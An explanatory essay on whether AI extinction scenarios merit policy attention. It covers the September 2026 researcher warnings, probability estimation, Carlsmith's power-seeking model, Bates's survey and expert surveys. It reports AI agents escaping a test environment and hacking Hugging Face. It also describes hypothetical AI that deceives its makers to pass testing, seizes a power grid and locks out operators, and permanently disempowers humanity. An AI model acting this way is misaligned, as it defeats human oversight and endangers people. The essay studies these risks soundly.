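# Whether AI extinction scenarios deserve policy attention when their probability is hard to estimate

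## The dispute and the terms it uses

An AI extinction scenario is a sequence of events in which artificial intelligence causes the death of every human. Some AI researchers put the chance of this at 10% or more, others put it near zero, and they share no method for settling the disagreement. Governments therefore have to decide whether and how to respond to a risk of extinction whose probability nobody knows how to measure. In September 2026, discussion of this problem spread from specialists to the US Congress and the general press.

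### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage in building a language model. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI smarter than the most capable people.

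Within a day, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and added his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as people intend. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the figure is Hubinger's personal view, not the company's. Both men fear systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger rates the risk from present models as low, and Coxon told CNN that they pose no risk of extinction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

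Reports soon blended the two statements. Coxon gave a deadline without a probability and was describing what other people believe, while Hubinger gave a probability for a window that runs to about September 2036. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date in the headline and credited both to Coxon, although the summary underneath quotes each man correctly. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) made the opposite error, attributing the phrase "within a decade" to Coxon. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would mean about 1% a year, and about 4% by the end of 2030. If the whole 10% applied to the period before the end of 2030, the yearly rate would be about 2.4%. A constant rate is surely too simple for Hubinger's view, since he thinks the danger lies in future systems, but it shows roughly how much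 the misquotation adds.

*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had been viewed more than 150 million times by 10 September. It traces part of the alarm to an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Politicians reacted within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, wanted urgent action, while the Republican leaders of the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, but told reporters he worried that the United States might lose its lead over China, according to *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* (The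 Indian Express).

### Three answers

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, rejected the warnings. He described them as fear of data centres and of change, dressed up in well-written tweets, and said that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could deal with whatever risks AI does pose. Michael is not a neutral judge, because his department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic had sued, as The Korea Daily notes. Because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, some observers took Hubinger's post for fear-based marketing. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios that he left before any of his equity vested. Motives on either side are weak evidence of whether the claim is true.

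Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, has a better argument for keeping extinction out of policy. He told CNN, in a report republished by Scripps News, that talk of an unfathomable superintelligence is fine for casual conversation, but legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that somebody could show it to be wrong. Both object that nobody has tied the extinction claim closely enough to the physical world for a legislator to use it, and this objection doesn't require them to prove that the probability is tiny. Forlini similarly complains that Coxon named no project to shut down and offered no documents. She is right about his evidence but less so about his remedies, since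 he did suggest a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models.

Some critics object instead that the subject distracts from existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. Because attention is limited, this argument would have some force even if the extinction risk were real.

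Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont takes the opposing position. In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, he called AI a national emergency and urged Congress to act. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that he granted his critics might turn out to be right about AI developing safely, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry." The reasoning is that a country that needlessly restricts AI loses some benefits but can change its mind later, whereas one that wrongly does nothing may be unable to correct its mistake. This asymmetry is the core of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm likely.

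The asymmetry is not enough to make the case on its own. If the size of a possible catastrophe were enough to justify action, whoever invented the largest one could dictate policy, however absurd the story. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Sanders avoids it by citing warnings from the people who build AI and its leading researchers, so his argument also depends on the risk being credible, even if it is not precisely measured. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a much-quoted advocate of drastic action, makes a different argument. He thinks extinction is the most likely outcome of the present course, so he doesn't need a special rule for uncertain dangers.

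Some people between these positions think the probabilities are worthless but the danger is worth taking seriously. An essay in Talking Points Memo, a political news site, says that the researchers who exchange such figures have no framework for assigning them, and compares the habit to a late-night student conversation. Yet it calls extinction "a very real risk" and warns against dismissing the insiders as salesmen. It draws on Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, who thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but finds Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disturbing. The essay suggests that people start from disasters they can picture, such as a rogue system that seizes the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest and locks the operators out, and ask whether companies are building something faster than they learn to control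 it. This gives a reason to prepare that doesn't depend on a probability estimate. However, it shifts the argument from extinction to lesser catastrophes, and the essay leaves open whether preparing for those would help against extinction.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and p(doom)

Soares describes extinction as "literally everyone on the planet dying, like the last human drawing the last breath". An event that killed 99% of today's 8.3 billion people would be by far the worst in history but would still leave 83 million alive, so evidence that AI could cause mass death is not by itself evidence that it could cause extinction.

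An existential catastrophe includes extinction and also any permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, even if people survive. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board during the week of Coxon's resignation, expects that superintelligence without better alignment would bring a permanent loss of control, after which, he wrote, "most people could die", which is not the same as extinction. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*. Solender's report omits the parenthesis, so the claim appears to be about extinction alone.

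p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains. They also use different time frames. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Hubinger uses a ten-year window. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without specifying extinction or a date. Stated figures run up to 99.99%, but ranking them together compares estimates of different outcomes over different periods.

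### Frequencies, credences and Knight's uncertainty

Probability can mean either a frequency or a credence, and people easily confuse the two. A frequency is calculated by counting past cases, such as the share of flights that crashed. The cases counted are called the reference class, and the answer depends on choosing a sensible one. A credence is a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something, and people can hold one about an event that has never happened. Every p(doom) is a credence. Hinton acknowledges that his own is very uncertain, and has told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

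Much of the public shock in September came from hearing a rough guess as a measured risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. The uncertainty is not reassuring, because a researcher who really has no idea could as easily be too low as too high.

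Credences can be partly checked. If a forecaster assigns a 10% probability to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should occur. No such series exists for extinction, and nobody would be alive to record it if it happened. Survival would not refute Hubinger either, because a risk only a little above 10% implies a nearly 90% chance that people will be alive in 2036. This difficulty is behind Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability, at least as it applies to the probability itself. Claims about the steps toward extinction, such as whether an AI system can resist being switched off, are much easier to test.

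The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, from symmetry, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others to be grouped with them, which leaves no record from which to calculate odds. The arrival of machines more capable than their makers looks like a clear case. Bayesian decision theorists reply that people have to act anyway, and that stating a credence at least exposes a judgement that would otherwise stay hidden. A later term, "deep uncertainty", describes cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model of how events unfold or even on the possible outcomes,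 and the AI dispute involves all three disagreements.

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 830 million lives, and a one-in-a-million chance gives 8,300. Governments spend money to prevent losses of either size, but they would not spend as much or accept as much disruption to prevent the smaller one. The formula appeals to people who want action because it makes severity count even when the probability is low. But the expected loss is no more reliable than the probability used to calculate it, which is a guess.

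### What "policy attention" can mean

Governments can respond to extinction scenarios with measures that impose very different burdens. Supporting research imposes little. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support work on the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Monitoring imposes a little more. Britain's AI Security Institute tests powerful models, and it examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release. Senator Ruben Gallego's proposed select committee on AI would also be a light measure, because it would not bind any company.

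Stronger policy proposals would impose mandatory duties on companies. Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune are writing a bill on catastrophic risks, and Klobuchar wants it to make developers test their models with government experts. A House bill from July would require independent security audits, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want a "kill switch" that lets a human shut down a system. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation.

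The most restrictive option is to halt AI development. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in late September, would outlaw superintelligence and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House version would forbid anyone to train a system that uses 10²⁵ or more computing operations until the department was fully staffed and its safety rules were in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that some reckless breaches would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

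Many people accept the lower part of this range but reject the top. Trump dismisses the extinction worry but has spoken in favour of kill switches, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Moran, who co-sponsors the kill-switch bill, insists that "we need AI to flourish". One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions damage the credibility of those who make them, but still endorsed the select committee.

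This is consistent because each measure has its own break-even reduction, the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that would make the measure worthwhile. That cut is tiny for a testing programme and far larger for a halt to advanced AI, because a halt would delay medical, scientific and commercial benefits. But a halt that worked might also lower the probability by much more than a testing programme could.

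## Attempts to calculate the probability

No policy can lower the probability of a catastrophe by more than the probability itself. A government weighing a halt to AI development would therefore want to know whether the chance of extinction is nearer to one in ten or one in a million. People can calculate such probabilities for some events.

A lottery that draws six balls from 49 has 49!/(6! × 43!) = 13,983,816 possible draws, so a single ticket has one chance in about 14 million of winning the jackpot. Anyone can calculate this without watching a draw, because the rules fix the possible outcomes and a fair machine makes them equally likely.

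The risk of dying on the road can be estimated from records of past deaths. In a hypothetical country of 60 million people where 3,000 die on the roads each year, an average resident's risk is 3,000 divided by 60 million, or one in 20,000 a year. If the deaths are independent of one another, the yearly total will typically vary by about 55 (the square root of 3,000) through chance, so the estimate is accurate to within a few per cent while roads and drivers stay much the same. Deciding whom to count is harder, because risk varies between groups. If 600,000 of the residents ride motorcycles and 600 of them die each year, a rider's risk is one in 1,000, 20 times the national average.

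### Three routes to a number

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think published estimates of the probability of AI extinction should have no role in government. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by a subjective estimate backed by a good track record. AI extinction has no past cases and no established theory from which to deduce its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, but they argue that officials who restrict people's freedom because of a number lack legitimacy unless they can explain where it came from.

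Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class, and choosing one always takes some judgement. For a coin, past tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which an insurer can tolerate. Reference classes for political events are harder to choose, although Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years studying forecasters, defends treating even a Greek exit from the euro as an example of a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI extinction, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these cases involved building a superintelligence or losing control of one, which are the steps in doubt.

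More data would not necessarily help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law (multiplying the toll by ten always divides the frequency by the same factor). Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a chance of about three in a billion that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger warns readers not to take the figure seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude and would have to continue for another seven. A very slight downward bend would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller, and the slope varied considerably even within the 50 years. Counting deaths from AI would be even less useful, because the count would describe today's systems and not the ones people fear.

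Forecasters can deduce a probability without past cases if they have a good enough theory. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who says before a stakeout that the chance of catching his man is exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the suspect is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and he treats everything else about the man's behaviour as fixed. Asteroid impacts are the closest real example, because physics connects the small impacts that astronomers have observed to the large ones that they haven't. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of government. Some forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain, but even a correct date would not show whether people could control the AI.

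The remaining option is to rely on judgement. Subjective probability is a respectable theory, but as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, it requires only that a person's credences be consistent with one another, not that they match the world. People normally trust a forecaster's hunches because of earlier successes, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any such record carries over to AI extinction. For example, a strong record of predicting elections gives nobody a reason to believe the same forecaster's prediction that aliens will land within a year.

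They add a statistical argument about two forecasters. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even for an event whose real chance is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong on only one question in a hundred. To have a 95% chance of the better score, F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, F would need about a trillion. If G's floor is ε, F's average advantage is of order ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score, while the random scatter in an average of N scores shrinks as 1/√N. N therefore has to be of order 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score,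 which gives 10⁸ and 10¹² when ε = 0.01.

This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because F and G forecast different events in the thought experiment. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels, and a rough calculation with the logarithmic score reduces the number needed to about 100,000. F and G would disagree on only about 1,000 of those, so a tournament of only very improbable events could show fairly quickly that G is the worse forecaster. But this runs into the reference-class problem again, because somebody would have to find a thousand settled questions that resemble AI extinction.

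Without feedback to correct them, guesses can be far off. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption within 50 years, so the friend says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Wording also affects estimates. In one survey, the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million when researchers asked for "1-in-X" odds and gave examples such as death by lightning. Guesses about extinction have no limits short of 0 and 100%, whereas anyone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is below 20 billion. If a respected thinker says 5% early on, others may settle near that figure and mistake their agreement for evidence.

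Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of these pressures raise the estimates. People who think AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high. They deliberately omit reasons why forecasters might aim too low, arguing that those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for legislators, but it isn't evidence about whether the true risk is high or low. Some biases lower estimates, and titotal mentions the habit of assuming that tomorrow will resemble today and the wish to avoid frightening information.

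### Replies to the sceptics

Forecasters reply, on Bayesian grounds, that it is better to state a subjective probability than to leave it implicit. Even "negligible" is an estimate, and readers will interpret it differently. Like AI extinction, nuclear escalation has few if any comparable past cases, but governments still have to judge whether a particular military move would make it more likely.

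Numbers also let people check one belief against another, which is hard to do with words such as "remote" and "unlikely". Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic also says that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's original estimate.

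Changes in a forecast can also be informative. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still ruling an invasion out. Russia invaded on 24 February. But invasions have a long history, and this forecast could be checked within weeks, so the example supports the general practice of stating probabilities more than it supports any particular figure for extinction.

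None of this fully answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using the figures to justify restricting people, not to the figures themselves. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Readers of the essay soon responded to this conclusion more directly. They argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should be tested against the possibility that the risk is large as well as the possibility that it is tiny.

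The reply works better against the claim that restrictions are "unnecessary" than against the claim that they are "likely to increase" the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor could in principle show that restrictions make AI more dangerous without estimating p(doom), just as a mechanic knows that worn brakes make a crash more likely without knowing the chance of a crash. They postponed that argument to a later essay. But to call restrictions unnecessary, they need some view of how large the danger is, and they argue that nobody has a reliable one.

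### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps so that readers can inspect the guesswork. He gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the six together. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they would gain by having power over people.

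The table lists Carlsmith's steps and his figures. The last two columns, added here for illustration, shift each of the first five figures by 10 to 20 percentage points, all down in the first column and all up in the second.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Shifted down | Shifted up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 45% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
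| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, yet look attractive to use, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 4. Some of them do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
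| Product | 5.1% | 0.6% | 20.9% |

His reasons are more useful than the exact numbers. He gives the third step only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to catch many dangerous systems unless they actively deceive their makers. On the fourth step, he expects smaller accidents to give warning first, so a trillion-dollar disaster would mean that people had failed to respond. He gives the fifth step only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, would still be very far from ending human power.

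The shifted columns show how sensitive the product is to the estimates for each step. If two people's answers differ by 20 to 40 points at each of the first five steps, and the same person is always more optimistic, their final probabilities differ by a factor of 35. The third and fifth steps alone account for a factor of nine. A shift of 20 points matters most where the starting figure is low, since going from 40% to 20% halves the result, while going from 80% to 70% reduces it by only an eighth. Carlsmith himself tried low and high values for the steps, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations on his mind at the time. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to above 10%, without assigning new values to the six steps.

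Carlsmith's 5% is his estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, which officials could easily mistake for extinction. None of his six steps requires everyone to die. Estimating the probability of extinction from this route would take a seventh factor, the chance that the loss of power leads to the death of every human, which could only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. The 5% already allows for warnings, regulation and commercial pressure to avoid disasters, so a government that reads it as the risk of doing nothing will think inaction safer than Carlsmith does. The estimate doesn't show how much a particular measure would change the risk, which policymakers need to know.

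Multiplying probabilities along a long chain of stages can also produce an estimate that is much too low. As an example, titotal cites a forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver from August 2015. Silver saw six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver's mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent, when surviving the early ones was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

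A toy example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is 50%. But most candidates who pass it are strong, so the chance of passing the second after passing the first is 82%, and the chance of passing the third after passing both is 89%. The chance of passing all six is about 27%, whereas using 50% for every stage gives 1.6%. AI might be similar. If controlling AI systems proved hard enough to allow a trillion-dollar disaster, that would be a reason to expect trouble at the next step too.

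Carlsmith knows about this danger and lists two related ones. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the final figure. The conclusion might also be true even if a step is false, for example if someone builds such a system out of curiosity when there is no strong incentive. He therefore regards the product of his estimates as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, and would add a percentage point or two. As a check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, as he more or less concedes, because he was used to thinking in the original six steps and deliberately kept his figures consistent.

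### Bates and the choice of average

Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, reuses Carlsmith's structure and reaches a much lower headline figure of 1.6%. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. For the survey, Bates assumed that human-level AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and asked only about catastrophes from AI that escapes human control. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

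Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the picks, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The 1.6% is their geometric mean, the 5,000th root of their product.

Low results are so common because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, so one low estimate makes the total low and no high estimate can raise it again. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that total unchanged. Bates concludes that averages are misleading when the inputs span orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

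This is right about the spread, but it doesn't follow that 1.6% is the probability to act on. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The geometric mean is 2%, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 40%, or about 20%. A commenter on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk* likewise argues that a geometric mean is the wrong way to combine probabilities across possible worlds. A calculation of expected loss should use the ordinary average. Because the computer picked each step's answer independently, the ordinary average of the simulated results should come out close to 18.7%, the figure that Bates started with. The simulation therefore shows how unevenly the risk might be distributed, but doesn't lower it.

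Bates took the method from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations although there ought to be many, but the analogy is only partial. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy contains ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, yet nobody should be surprised to see none. That average is a number of civilisations, which doesn't tell us how likely it is that there are any, whereas the AI calculation already averages the probability of a single event.

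The data also have problems, and Bates acknowledges most of them. The method fails if the steps are correlated, which is Silver's mistake in another form. The survey records what people interested in AI risk believe, and their beliefs may all be wrong in the same direction. Bates also changed answers of 0% to 1% before running the simulation. Any zero the simulation sampled would have made the geometric mean zero, so the headline figure depends heavily on how the most dismissive answers are handled.

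The calculations still suggest a direction for research. If the danger is either very low or very high, a government that prepares for a middling risk will be wrong in both cases, and finding out which case it faces could be worth a great deal of money. Bates singles out the question of whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, which separates the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones particularly well and accounts for most of the gap between the experts in the survey and everyone else. The experts gave an average chance of 76% that such an AI, once it had the means to do great damage, would permanently disempower humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents.

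### Risk models of 2025 and 2026

Later work starts from different structures. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways in which humanity might come through. Scientific barriers might prevent extremely powerful AI, or people might ban the research. Failing that, the systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that do. Doom requires all four stories to fail, so its probability is the product of four failure probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. If each fails with a probability of 50%, the product is about 6%. At 80% each it is 41%. (These inputs are illustrations too.)

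Carlsmith's figure is too low if he has missed a route to catastrophe, while a calculation from survival stories is too high if it omits a way to survive, such as a world in which many powerful AI systems keep one another in check. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival-stories argument, Grossi (2025) adds that the stories depend on one another, so a person with no idea which ones will fail should assign a higher probability to doom than it might first appear. He also thinks such linear models blur the line between risk and uncertainty.

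*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes two older engineering tools for estimating probabilities that analysts of catastrophic AI risk are starting to borrow. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a power cut at a nuclear plant, and follows the possible consequences, with a probability at each branch. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster through AND and OR gates to its possible causes. If a meltdown requires both a loss of coolant and the failure of a backup pump, and these have independent chances of one in 1,000 and one in 100 a year, the combined chance is one in 100,000. Engineers can estimate the pump's chance of failure by testing pumps. For catastrophic AI risks, according to the report, experts dispute both the structure of the tree and the numbers in it.

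*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines scenarios of this kind with two ways of handling uncertainty. Monte Carlo simulation draws the inputs from ranges thousands of times, as Bates did, and produces a spread of outcomes instead of a single figure. A Bayesian network represents how some events make others more likely, so it can account for the correlations that made Silver's forecast fail. Both methods improve on multiplying six numbers, although the paper describes quantitative risk modelling for AI as "still in its infancy".

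The approach works best for harms that already occur, because they provide a baseline that extinction does not. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first uses data to model a baseline of cyberattacks without AI. It then estimates how much AI adds, partly from scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill, and runs the result through a Bayesian network. People and language models both supply estimates of AI's effect, so the model still relies on judgement, but only to adjust a measured baseline, and researchers can check the adjustment against later attacks.

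*Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a model from insurance, the compound Poisson process. Harmful events occur randomly at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected total loss over a period is the rate multiplied by the average loss and the length of the period. In the paper's simplest case, loss sizes follow an exponential distribution. The paper also extends the example to a more general random process.

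The estimated probability of extinction depends almost entirely on that choice of distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that the average AI disaster killed a million people. With an exponential distribution, the chance that any one disaster kills all 8.3 billion is e⁻⁸³⁰⁰, a decimal point followed by about 3,600 zeros. With a power law that has the same average (an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 500,000 deaths), the chance is roughly four in a billion. Both distributions could fit a record of smaller disasters tolerably well, and no AI accident so far has been nearly large enough to distinguish them.

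## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

When neither records nor theory can supply a probability, researchers usually ask experts for estimates. Many of the figures quoted in public come from a few surveys and forecasting exercises, whose organisers asked different people about different disasters with different deadlines. Those differences explain some, but far from all, of the gap between an estimate of 0.38% and one of 20%.

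### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

About half of the respondents estimated how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A randomly chosen quarter answered the same question with a 100-year limit; their median was 5% and their mean was 14.4%. The remaining quarter estimated how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

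The question about loss of control produced a higher median than the broader question about AI causing the catastrophe by any means. This is odd, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause the catastrophe, so a catastrophe caused that way can't be more probable than one caused by AI in general. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

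The answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of replies to the general question ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With 1,321 replies, the standard error of the mean is 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points, so the survey measured its respondents' average opinion quite precisely. That average could still be far from the truth, because a large sample averages out individual errors but not shared ones.

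AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian press, reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, again with no deadline, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

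The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents change their minds. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In the later round, 51% gave at least that chance across the three versions of the question combined.

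In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents in the later round gave a probability of 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That seems right as a description of the field, but it gives an outsider no reason to assume the probability is zero.

### Who replies, and what they have in mind

With a response rate of 10% or 15%, nonrespondents could in principle change a survey's results completely. Paul Christiano gave an example in a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If researchers who worry about the risk were three times as likely to respond as those who don't, the share giving it at least 10% would be about 20% instead of 40%. He called this a significant revision, but a fifth of researchers would still hold that view.

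AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the bias is probably small. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given those impacts little or very little thought had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

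This last finding is good evidence that activists did not create the headline figure. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same median answer as people who have studied it, the figure may reflect little expertise.

Self-selection can be severe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a slightly altered version of the general question. The mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. The organisers had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development and offered answers as ranges, so the audience's composition doesn't explain the whole difference.

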